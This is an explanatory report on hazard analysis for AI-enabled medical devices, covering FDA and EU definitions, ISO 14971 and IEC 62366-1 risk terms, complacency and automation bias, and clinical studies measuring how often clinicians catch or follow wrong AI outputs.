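# Hazard Analysis of Human Oversight Errors in AI-Enabled Medical Devices

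## AI-enabled medical devices and the analysis of their hazards

An AI-enabled medical device is a medical device with at least one function that relies on an AI model. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and an insulin pump that calculates its own doses. Manufacturers often judge the mistakes of such devices tolerable because a person can intervene before they cause harm. A radiologist also looks at the mammogram, and the wearer of the pump can stop it. This person, whether a clinician, patient or carer, is the supervisor. Supervisors can also make oversight errors, which include failing to detect or correct a wrong output and rejecting a correct one. Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that examines how errors like these, combined with the device's own, could injure someone, and how likely that is.

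The usual definition of an AI-enabled medical device comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States. In FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for manufacturers, an AI-enabled device is one with at least one software function that uses a model to achieve its intended purpose. A model is a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new input data. The draft has separate terms for the model, the function and the whole device. This distinction matters for safety because a manufacturer can measure a model's accuracy on stored images without learning anything about what a radiologist does with the results. The draft also defines users broadly, to include the people who interpret the output, technicians, patients, caregivers and the administrators who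 decide how a device fits into care. An administrator who raises an alert threshold changes what the supervisor sees. The document is still a draft, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US law excludes from the definition of a medical device software for hospital administration, for healthy living unrelated to disease, for patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Whether the FDA regulates such software therefore depends partly on whether a person can check it.

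In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that about 1,450 AI-enabled devices had US authorisation, most of them in the middle of three risk classes. By September the trade publication MedTech Dive had reported a government figure of more than 1,500 devices, none of which used generative AI, which produces text or images. Radiology accounts for the largest share, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, AuntMinnie's account of a study that classified every device on the FDA's public list. Much of what researchers know about supervising these devices therefore concerns people looking at images.

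### Three forms of supervision

In the simplest arrangement, the device produces a mark, a measurement or a score, and a reader checks it against other evidence before acting. How well this works depends on what other evidence is available. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram can look at the mammogram itself, but a doctor who receives a score for the risk of a future heart attack has much less to check it against, because the outcome won't be known for years.

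A clinician may instead edit a report that the device has drafted. a2z Radiology AI, the developer of a tool with European certification but no US clearance, describes software that detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans and sends them to the hospital's reporting system, which can turn them into draft text. The company says the physician independently reviews the complete scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis. This describes how the work should be done, but gives little indication of how closely a busy radiologist will look once a plausible draft is on the screen. *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, by Morton, reports a study of x-ray drafting in a live clinic, where documentation became 15.5% more efficient with no decrease in clinical accuracy. Such an average can still hide individual errors that passed from draft to final report. Omissions are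 especially hard to catch because the editor has no sentence to correct.

In the third form, a patient or nurse supervises a device that acts by itself. The standard case is a closed-loop device, which measures something in the body, such as blood glucose, and adjusts the treatment in response. The device makes these adjustments without prior approval, so the supervisor has to notice when something is going wrong and step in, perhaps within minutes or after being asleep.

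The FDA set out a finer scale in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper is not policy, and the FDA is taking comments on it until 19 October. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's four levels of activity: the device gives information without directing anyone, directs an action, takes an action under a professional's supervision, or acts with full autonomy. A second axis records how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. MedTech Dive gives examples of both. The heart-attack score belongs at the lowest level of activity. Two devices that act with full autonomy can differ greatly in the harm they risk, as when one prescribes antibiotics for strep throat and the other starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

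Lenz compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. On this view, the more a device does alone, the less oversight it gets and the more likely a wrong output is to cause harm. The comparison is a reasonable first approximation, but independence of action is only a proxy for probability. According to the law firm WSGR's summary of the discussion paper, a function that only reports a measurement can carry significant risk if its users cannot judge whether the measurement is correct. A device with little autonomy can therefore still lack effective human oversight. The risk of the same output may also depend on whether the user is a patient or a professional, or a generalist or a specialist.

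### The risk process of ISO 14971

ISO 14971 sets out a fixed sequence of steps for the manufacturer to follow. The manufacturer describes the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and traces how each could lead to injury. It then estimates each risk and compares it with limits it set beforehand, because the standard does not specify an acceptable level. If a risk exceeds the limit, the manufacturer reduces it and estimates it again. The standard defines its terms precisely, and most of them have looser meanings in everyday English. The table applies them to an invented device, an AI tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for the one radiologist who reads them.

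| Term | Meaning | In the breast-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A wrong result: no mark on an image that shows a cancer |
| Sequence of events | The steps that lead from the hazard to someone's exposure | The tool leaves the cancer unmarked; the reader does not find it either; the clinic sends an all-clear |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance in which people are exposed to a hazard | A woman with an untreated cancer believes that she is healthy |
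| Harm | Injury or damage to health | The cancer spreads before anyone diagnoses it |
| Severity | How bad the possible consequences are | Permanent injury or death |
| Risk | The probability of the harm combined with its severity | How often such delays do harm, and how grave it is |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces a risk or keeps it within a set level | For example, a more sensitive model |
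| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the controls | The cancers that tool and reader still miss, and the harm that follows |

A device can be hazardous even when nothing in it is broken. In the textbook *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, Elahi (2022) distinguishes a fault, an anomalous condition in a part, from a failure, the inability to achieve a purpose, and notes that a failure can occur without a fault. AI models routinely fail in this way. A tool specified to find 90% of cancers will miss about one in ten while working as intended, and no self-test will detect a problem.

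Manufacturers usually rate severity on a short scale. The scale in Elahi's templates has five ranks: negligible (inconvenience or passing discomfort), minor, major, critical (permanent impairment or irreversible injury) and fatal. A missed cancer ranks as critical or fatal. The tool can also wrongly mark healthy tissue, which leads to an unnecessary recall and perhaps a biopsy. This is a different hazardous situation with a lower severity, and it needs its own analysis.

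The standard ranks safer design first among risk controls, followed by protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then warnings, instructions and training. It is disputed when a manufacturer may count the clinician's review as a control. The standard also requires the manufacturer to check whether a control creates new risks. In the screening tool, a lower threshold for marking would catch more cancers, but it would also show the reader more false marks, and the reader might start to dismiss all marks. Once the controls are in place, the manufacturer weighs the overall residual risk against the medical benefit. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps collecting information that could overturn its estimates. This monitoring is particularly important for AI because a supervisor can hardly compensate for a decline in performance that nobody can see. The FDA draft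 describes how the data that reach a device can change over time, for example when the systems that supply its inputs change, in ways that affect performance but may not be evident to users.

### Where the supervisor's failure enters

ISO 14971 illustrates the probability of harm as a product of two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises. P2 is the probability that the situation, once it exists, leads to harm. So:

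probability of harm = P1 × P2

In breast screening, the reader's error contributes to P1. A woman can go home with an undetected cancer if the tool leaves it unmarked and the reader misses it, or if the tool marks it correctly and the reader dismisses the mark. The reader has no further role once the all-clear has gone out, so P2 depends on how fast the tumour grows, whether she notices a symptom, and when her next screening is due. Estimating P2 requires clinical expertise, whereas estimating P1 requires knowledge of the model and of how people behave when they work with it.

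Drafted reports follow the same pattern, with the radiologist's signature as the dividing line. When a device acts by itself, however, the supervisor can respond only after the patient has been exposed. If an insulin pump delivers too much, for example, the patient is exposed as soon as the dose goes in. A patient who feels the symptoms and eats some sugar has not prevented the hazardous situation but has made harm less likely, so this kind of supervision lowers P2.

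An analyst could instead define the hazardous situation as an overdose that goes uncorrected for half an hour, which would move the patient's vigilance into P1. Either definition is defensible, but the analyst must not count the same vigilance in both P1 and P2. If patients stop nine overdoses in ten, their vigilance cuts the risk to a tenth. Counting it twice would make the risk appear to fall to a hundredth, ten times lower than it really is.

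### Reasoning forward and reasoning back

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts from a possible failure and works forward to its effects. The analyst lists the parts of a device, or the steps of a task, and identifies how each could fail. Each failure mode gets a row in a table. In Elahi's template, the row also lists the failure's causes, local effects, end effects and existing mitigations, followed by ratings for severity, frequency and the chance of detecting the failure in time. For the screening tool, one row might start with "no mark on a visible cancer" and go on to list the missing prompt, the reader's decision and the delayed diagnosis. Another might start with the reader looking only at the areas that the tool has marked. The method is thorough because the analyst must examine every part, but it covers failures one at a time, which is a drawback when the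 harm requires two of them together.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from a harmful event to its causes. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram, say "a woman with breast cancer receives an all-clear", and asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until every branch ends in an event simple enough to estimate its probability. AND and OR gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, as when the tool leaves the cancer unmarked and the reader fails to find it. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The all-clear can follow from that double miss or from the reader's dismissal of a correct mark. The analyst can then calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities at the ends of the branches. The tree shows combinations of causes well, but only for the harmful event the analyst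 thought to put at the top.

### The screening tool in figures

Both methods need numbers, and the ones used here are invented, like the screening tool itself. Suppose that 10,000 screens contain 60 cancers. The tool alone misses 10% of them (6) and finds the other 54. The reader, working unaided, misses 15% (9).

If nobody checked the tool, P1 would be 6 in 10,000 screens. On the frequency scale in Elahi's templates, applied per screen, that counts as "probable", the second highest of five bands. The next band down starts below 1 in 10,000, so the reader would have to catch more than five in six of the tool's misses to lower this route by one band. Anyone who relies on the reader to make the tool acceptable is assuming a catch rate close to that.

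For the two together, the count of missed cancers has two components:

missed cancers = 6 × m + 54 × d

Here m is the share of the tool's misses that the reader also misses, and d is the share of the tool's correct marks that the reader dismisses. A reader who always agreed with the tool would have an m of 1 and a d of 0, and the clinic would miss 6 cancers. If the reader caught half of the tool's misses and dismissed none of its correct marks, the clinic would miss 3. But d applies to nine times as many cancers as m does, so an increase in d adds nine times as many missed cancers as an equal increase in m. If the reader caught none of the tool's misses and dismissed three of its 54 correct marks, the clinic would miss 9, the same as with no tool.

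Neither m nor d can be calculated from the two error rates. A test of the tool alone gives the 6, and a test of the reader alone gives the 9, but neither test shows whether the two tend to miss the same cancers, or how the reader behaves when a mark is present or absent on the screen. WSGR reports that the FDA's discussion paper allows for this in the case of generative AI, where it may sometimes be right to evaluate the human and AI as a team rather than the AI alone. The screening clinic needs to know how many of the 60 cancers it misses when the reader supervises the tool, which neither test measures.

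## Which human failures count: use error, foreseeable misuse, complacency and automation bias

A radiologist who supervises the screening tool can miss a cancer because they overlook the tumour while studying the image, have stopped opening images that the tool left unmarked, or work to a quota that leaves no time to look. The patient suffers the same delay in each case, but the manufacturer's duties differ. Two international standards and an EU law classify such behaviour, and a manufacturer may leave some of it out of its hazard analysis.

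### The definitions

IEC 62366-1 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for usability engineering, the work of designing and testing a device so that people can use it safely. Its first edition, *Medical devices* (2015), divides all use into normal and abnormal use, and normal use into correct use and use error. ISO 14971, the risk management standard, has no category of abnormal use. Its third edition, *Medical devices* (2019), defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" instead. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, gives the same phrase a somewhat different meaning.

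| Term | Source | Meaning | Must the manufacturer analyse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | IEC 62366-1 | Operation according to the instructions, or to accepted practice if the device has none | Yes |
| Use error | IEC 62366-1 | A user's act or omission that leads to a result other than the manufacturer intended or the user expected | Yes |
| Correct use | IEC 62366-1 | Normal use without use error | Yes |
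| Abnormal use | IEC 62366-1 | A deliberate violation of normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably control further through the user interface | Not under this standard |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 14971 | Use the manufacturer did not intend but which readily predictable human behaviour can produce | Yes |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | EU AI Act | Use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems | Yes, for high-risk systems |

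Whether an action is a use error depends on its result. Suppose the instructions for the screening tool require a full reading of every image, and a reader only glances at one. The glance is a use error if the tool has missed a cancer, but not if the tool is right, because then the glance doesn't change the result. An analyst who looks only at bad outcomes will therefore overlook most of the behaviour that causes them.

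Two notes in IEC's text fit AI awkwardly. One excludes device malfunctions from use error, and the other excludes device failures from the "hazard-related use scenarios" that a manufacturer has to describe, unless a use error caused the failure. A tool specified to find 90% of cancers has not malfunctioned when it misses one, so the notes are weak grounds for excluding a reader's failure to catch that miss from the usability analysis. A manufacturer could still argue for excluding it because the missed cancer begins with the device. A usability team that accepted this argument would leave out every scenario that starts with a wrong output, which are the scenarios the supervisor is there to handle.

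The FDA's wording avoids this problem. ACRP's *Device Use Error*, a glossary entry for clinical researchers, gives the agency's definition. The result must not be "caused solely by device failure" and must have led to harm or been able to. The word "solely" means that a use error can still count when the device and the reader both fail. FDA's *Human Factors*, a page on reporting such events, adds that the cause may be a poorly designed device or a situation that promoted incorrect use.

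### What a manufacturer may set aside

An act counts as abnormal use only if it is deliberate, it violates normal use, and the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control it through the interface. The amended edition of IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) changed "intentional" to "deliberate" in the definition but kept these conditions. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, gives the example of a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator because they are distracting.

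Manufacturers have an incentive to classify errors as abnormal use because the usability process does not assess or reduce its risks. IEC's standard treats conscious disregard of safety information as abnormal use, but only if users can perceive and understand the information and it supports correct use in the intended environment. An instruction that takes ten minutes to follow does not support correct use in a clinic that allows two. A line in the manual telling readers to review every image therefore does not, by itself, put every careless reader outside the analysis. Safety information also ranks last among the permitted controls.

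According to Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating*, the FDA's 2016 guidance describes abnormal use as abuse or sabotage, while the IEC's term covers a much wider range of intentional acts. A radiologist who skips images to keep up with the day's list is not committing sabotage, so a manufacturer would find it harder to exclude this behaviour as abnormal use in the United States.

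ISO 14971 covers foreseeable misuse, which, according to ISO's notes, can be intentional or unintentional and can involve professionals as well as lay users. The Johner Institute concludes that foreseeable abnormal use falls outside IEC 62366-1 but within ISO 14971. Its example is a patient who shares single-use lancets with relatives against the instructions. The manufacturer need not write a use scenario for this but has to include it in the risk analysis. Only unforeseeable misuse falls outside both standards, such as a surgeon using a disposable general-purpose scalpel for experimental microsurgery on the brain.

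The Johner Institute treats an act as foreseeable after it has happened once. ISO's definition has no such threshold, but a manufacturer that has received a complaint about an act could hardly claim it was unforeseeable. Manufacturers of AI devices can therefore exclude very little careless supervision from the risk file, though they may argue about which document it belongs in.

The AI Act departs from a definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse that has barely changed in decades. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the online technical dictionary Electropedia, gives a definition from a 1999 guide that is almost the same as the one in ISO 14971. The Act's definition adds interaction with other systems. If a hospital's reporting software turned the absence of a mark into the sentence "no abnormality", the screening tool would be issuing diagnoses even though no reader had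 misused it. The Act also measures misuse against the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. Careless reading therefore counts as misuse under the Act only if the provider specified careful reading.

### Complacency and automation bias

These classes describe what a user did and whether the manufacturer could have expected it. They do not explain why a trained radiologist would overlook a visible tumour. Psychologists use the terms complacency and automation bias for this, but IEC 62366-1 defines neither. Complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because the supervisor expects it to work. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. When a tool marks nothing on a mammogram, a complacent reader never examines the lower corner, whereas a biased reader sees a suspicious density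 there and dismisses it because the tool did not mark it. The two errors would look the same in the clinic's records but need different remedies. More reading time might help the complacent reader but is less likely to help the biased one, who has already seen the density.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. A reader tested in a quiet room with no other tasks may therefore check the tool far more carefully than they would between phone calls. The review presents complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention, so an analyst cannot always tell which one occurred.

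Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes by what the supervisor did. In an error of omission, the supervisor fails to act because the device gave no prompt, as when a reader sends an all-clear for a cancer the device didn't mark. In an error of commission, the supervisor acts on a wrong prompt, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute errors of both kinds to automation bias, so an omission is not necessarily a sign of complacency and can also come from bias, as when the biased reader dismisses the density.

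*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes the two failures by the type of device error. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. Participants ran a simulated process-control system with a decision aid that worked perfectly until it suddenly failed, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than missing advice did. The result comes from a simulation rather than a clinic, but it raises the question of how the screening tool should report images in which it finds no tumour. If the tool misses a tumour and leaves the image blank, it gives the reader no advice, but if it prints "normal", it gives wrong advice. The software has made the same mistake either way, but the reader may find "normal" harder to overrule.

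A model can also omit a finding that it is able to report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), a preprint, tested four general-purpose models on 64 text scenarios that paired a lung nodule with a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. The models mentioned the second finding in 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and nearly every time when asked for all significant findings. The study used general chatbots and template-written texts, not authorised devices reading scans, but the results suggest a plausible route to an omission error: a clinician asks a narrow question, receives a correct answer, and nothing prompts them to look further.

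### Rejecting a correct output

A supervisor can also fail by trusting the device too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) proposed four terms that cover both too much and too little trust. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers introduce automation without due regard for its effects on the people who work with it. The paper's "misuse" differs from misuse in ISO 14971, because a radiologist who relies too heavily on a tool may still be using it for the purpose the manufacturer intended.

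The screening example shows how disuse develops. Suppose the tool wrongly marks 5% of healthy screens, which is also an invented figure. Among 10,000 screens, it then produces 497 false marks and 54 correct ones, so about nine in ten marks are false. A reader who learns from experience that most marks are wrong is right, but may then dismiss a correct one more readily.

In IEC terms that dismissal is a use error, because the manufacturer intended the mark to lead to a recall. ISO's standard excludes decisions on the use of a device in a particular clinical procedure, but this exclusion covers the choice to use the device for a given patient, not the reader's clinical judgement about a mark. The threshold the manufacturer sets largely determines how readers respond to a stream of mostly false marks, and the manufacturer can test that response. Counting only excessive trust would also make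 a device appear safer whenever a design change made readers more suspicious, even if they began to dismiss correct marks.

### Five cases

A reader might glance at an image, see no reason to disagree with the tool and move on. If the tool was wrong, this is a use error under IEC 62366-1. It is also foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971 if the instructions require the reader to read each image fully. Abnormal use is a poor fit because the reader probably believes that the glance was a check. The psychological cause could be complacency, or automation bias if the reader noticed something but deferred to the tool. The manufacturer could have made the reader record a finding before seeing the tool's marks. The hospital could have allowed more time and the reader could have looked longer, but the manufacturer has no control over either.

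If the instructions require a complete reading, a reader who deliberately skips every image that the tool marks as normal violates normal use. This makes the act a candidate for abnormal use, but the classification also depends on whether the interface could have prevented it. Software can refuse to close a case while images remain unopened, so a manufacturer that has not considered such a lock cannot yet claim to have exhausted reasonable controls. A lock does not ensure that the reader examines the images, since a reader can click through 40 of them in a few seconds. Skipping them remains foreseeable misuse even with a lock, especially if the company advertised the tool as a way to save time. If the manufacturer had intended the tool to rule out normal images without a reader, the same conduct would be correct use, and the manufacturer would have had to show that the tool was safe on its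 own.

A triage tool moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list but is not meant to diagnose. Suppose an emergency doctor sees no flag on a head scan and sends the patient home. This is foreseeable misuse under both the ISO and AI Act definitions, because the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose. Under IEC 62366-1, it is a use error if the doctor misunderstood what a missing flag meant. The Johner Institute attributes such mistakes to a "good user" with a wrong mental model of the device. If the doctor knew the limitation and went ahead, the case is closer to abnormal use. The manufacturer was best placed to prevent this misuse, by showing flags only in the radiologist's list or by making a missing flag look different from a negative result. The hospital also decides who can see the flags at night, when there may be no radiologist on site.

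The classes work least well when a hospital raises each radiologist's daily reading quota because it now has AI. IEC's standard defines a user as a person who operates or handles the device. A hospital is a "responsible organization", accountable for the device's use and maintenance, so its decision about quotas is neither use error nor abnormal use. The decision is abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and the hospital could have prevented it most directly. The manufacturer must still specify the use environment, including conditions such as frequency of use, and IEC recognises a mismatch between user and environment as a source of use error. The quota therefore belongs in the analysis as a cause of the radiologists' mistakes. The manufacturer can also state the reading speed at which it tested the tool and warn the hospital when actual speeds exceed it. The FDA's draft guidance counts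 administrators as users, so under that guidance the analysis could cover the quota decision itself.

Finally, a clinician signs drafted reports without reading them. The clinician has not even glanced at the reports, so cannot believe they were checked, and the instructions are likely to forbid signing them unread. Of the five cases, this is the best candidate for abnormal use. It is still foreseeable misuse, because a fluent draft and a long worklist make it easy to predict. The software can record whether the clinician has opened the scan and prevent signing until they have. A manufacturer that offered one-click signing of whole batches would have little basis for calling the result abnormal use. The clinician is mainly responsible for the individual act, but a hospital could have discovered the habit by comparing signing times with report lengths. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi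 and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence rather than the formal presence of a human, which is all that an unread signature provides.

### Is complacency a fault?

"Complacency" sounds like a criticism, and for years researchers inferred it from missed failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers performed two flight tasks manually while automation monitored the simulated engines. They noticed fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, the problem largely disappeared.

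Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor industrial plants, objected to inferring complacency from missed faults. He made the argument with Toshiyuki Inagaki in *Attention and complacency* (2000) and again in 2003. An operator with many displays cannot watch them all continuously. The best strategy is to check each one at a rate that reflects how often it goes wrong, what a missed fault would cost and what the operator neglects while looking at it. A source that almost never fails needs only an occasional look. Even an operator who followed this strategy perfectly would therefore miss some faults. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than the best strategy required. Moray called operators who check at the right rate "eutactic" and those who check too often "sceptical".

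The argument has some merit for the screening tool. The 9,449 unmarked screens contain 6 cancers, or about one in 1,575, while the 551 marked screens contain 54, or about one in ten. If a careful reading takes a minute and the reader can find half of the tool's misses, reading all the unmarked screens takes about 157 hours and finds three cancers, which is more than 50 hours per cancer. A reader who doesn't have time to read every screen carefully should clearly spend most of the available time on the marked ones.

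A person can look at something and still miss it. Shin recounts an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted, although many had looked straight at it. Someone who saw only the outcome might have concluded that the radiologists had not checked the scan.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) responded to Moray by trying to meet his standard. They gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant and recorded which readings they opened before accepting a diagnosis. Participants opened fewer readings than the known set required for full verification. This method measures checking directly, without waiting for a missed fault. But full verification is not necessarily the best strategy in Moray's sense, because it ignores the time and effort the checks take. The experiment shows incomplete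 checking, and whether that amounts to complacency depends on how much the omitted checks were worth.

A more damaging objection is that Moray's strategy requires a reasonable estimate of how often the device fails, which the supervisor may not have. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient-safety professionals, reports that users rely on a particular system according to how reliable it seems from their experience with it. It cites earlier work in which people became less likely to question automation that they perceived as right at least 70% of the time. The screening tool is right on about 95% of screens. Its reader sees the false marks every day but may not learn of a missed cancer until the woman returns with symptoms, perhaps to another hospital. The reader therefore comes to believe that unmarked images are safer than they are, and given that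 belief may reasonably check them less often than the true rate of misses warrants.

The calculation also depends on whose interests are counted. Fifty hours of reading to find one more cancer is a heavy burden for a radiologist with a full list, but a screening programme might gladly accept it, and the woman with the cancer certainly would. A radiologist can therefore allocate attention sensibly within a working day that the hospital has made too short. Blaming the radiologist for complacency in that situation misplaces the fault, although the criticism would be fair if the radiologist had ample time and still did not look.

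Hazard analysis does not have to settle whether users are to blame for checking a reliable device less. If doing so is reasonable, as Moray argues, it is also more predictable, and ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to analyse misuse that results from readily predictable behaviour. Manufacturers that advertise a very low error rate also give users a reason to stop checking.

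## How well clinicians catch the errors of AI devices

The screening example has two unknowns: m, the share of the tool's misses that the reader also misses, and d, the share of its correct marks that the reader dismisses. Estimating them requires studies in which clinicians see some wrong outputs. Some researchers use a real model and record how clinicians respond when it errs. Others plant errors, which gives them more cases to count, but they must decide how obvious to make each one.

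### Errors the model makes itself

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had initially answered correctly in 48 of these, and they stayed correct in 31. They had initially answered incorrectly in the other 44, and they corrected none of them.

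*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model's prediction on the screen. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. Of these 120, the pathologists were correct in 26 and gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 93.

If m covers every wrong output and d every correct one, the published counts give these values:

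| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with the model's output | 736 | 5,264 |
| Model wrong | 92 | 120 |
| Clinician's final answer also wrong | 61 | 94 |
| **m** | **66%** | **78%** |
| Model right | 644 | 5,144 |
| Clinician's final answer wrong anyway | 67 | 366 |
| **d** | **10%** | **7%** |

The m of 78% comes mostly from errors that pathologists also made without the model, not from deference to it. Of the 93 pathology diagnoses that matched a wrong prediction, 81 were also wrong without the model, and only 12 had been correct. Pathologists working alone were wrong in about 17% of all cases, but in at least two-thirds of the cases that the model got wrong. Evidently, the same tissue is difficult for both. An analyst who took 17% as the chance that a pathologist misses a model error would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than four, and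 training against automation bias would close little of that gap.

The values of d are much lower, but clinicians made more of their final errors when the model was right, because both models usually were. In the pathology trial, 366 of the 460 wrong final diagnoses were made with a correct prediction on the screen, as were 67 of the 128 wrong final answers to the dermatology questions. Some of these clinicians may have considered the correct answer and rejected it, while others may have paid it little attention.

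Published rates of automation bias are often shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, which makes them look reassuring. The pathology trial's 12 harmful changes of mind are 0.2% of all assisted diagnoses but 10% of those with a wrong prediction. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, with advice from a model. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They gave up a wrong judgement for correct advice only 29 times, so their changes of mind did more harm than good. The rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7% under time pressure, although the experts' estimates became less accurate. Because the 7% is a share of all assessments, an analyst can't use it as the probability that an expert follows a wrong output.

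### Errors the researchers plant

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a trial of physicians' responses to deliberate errors in AI advice in *Trust or Verify?*, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left them unaltered for the rest. Reviewers who did not know which physicians had received the errors scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference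 of 14.0 points after adjustment.

That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases had no planted error for either group, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. The trial shows that trained physicians still follow wrong advice, but it can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had it.

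The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct recommendations greatly improved their decisions, while wrong ones lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

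In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

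| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. If a device is usually right, a manufacturer that tests only average accuracy could therefore overlook a large difference between its readers. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, a wrong BI-RADS rating does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care, so these figures are not direct estimates of m for the screening tool.

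The problem predates current AI, and Alberdi and colleagues studied incorrect prompts in computer-aided mammography in 2004. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises early evidence that wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. It also cites a population-scale comparison in which accuracy was 0.871 with computer-aided detection and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

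Some of the effect may not be specific to AI. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced clinicians' accuracy regardless of its supposed source. This suggests that a hospital would not solve the problem by presenting an AI device's output as a colleague's opinion.

### Explanations and warnings

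Jabbour and colleagues examined reliance on wrong AI advice in a 2023 randomised study with written cases. Later evidence gives little support to many developers' hope that clinicians will catch more errors if the device shows its reasons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

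Chanda and colleagues' experiment suggests that physicians are more likely to abandon a correct answer when cited sources appear to support the model's wrong one. Physicians judged whether at least one cited source supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. When the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. When the model was right, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the correct one in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support, compared with 17 of 50 without it.

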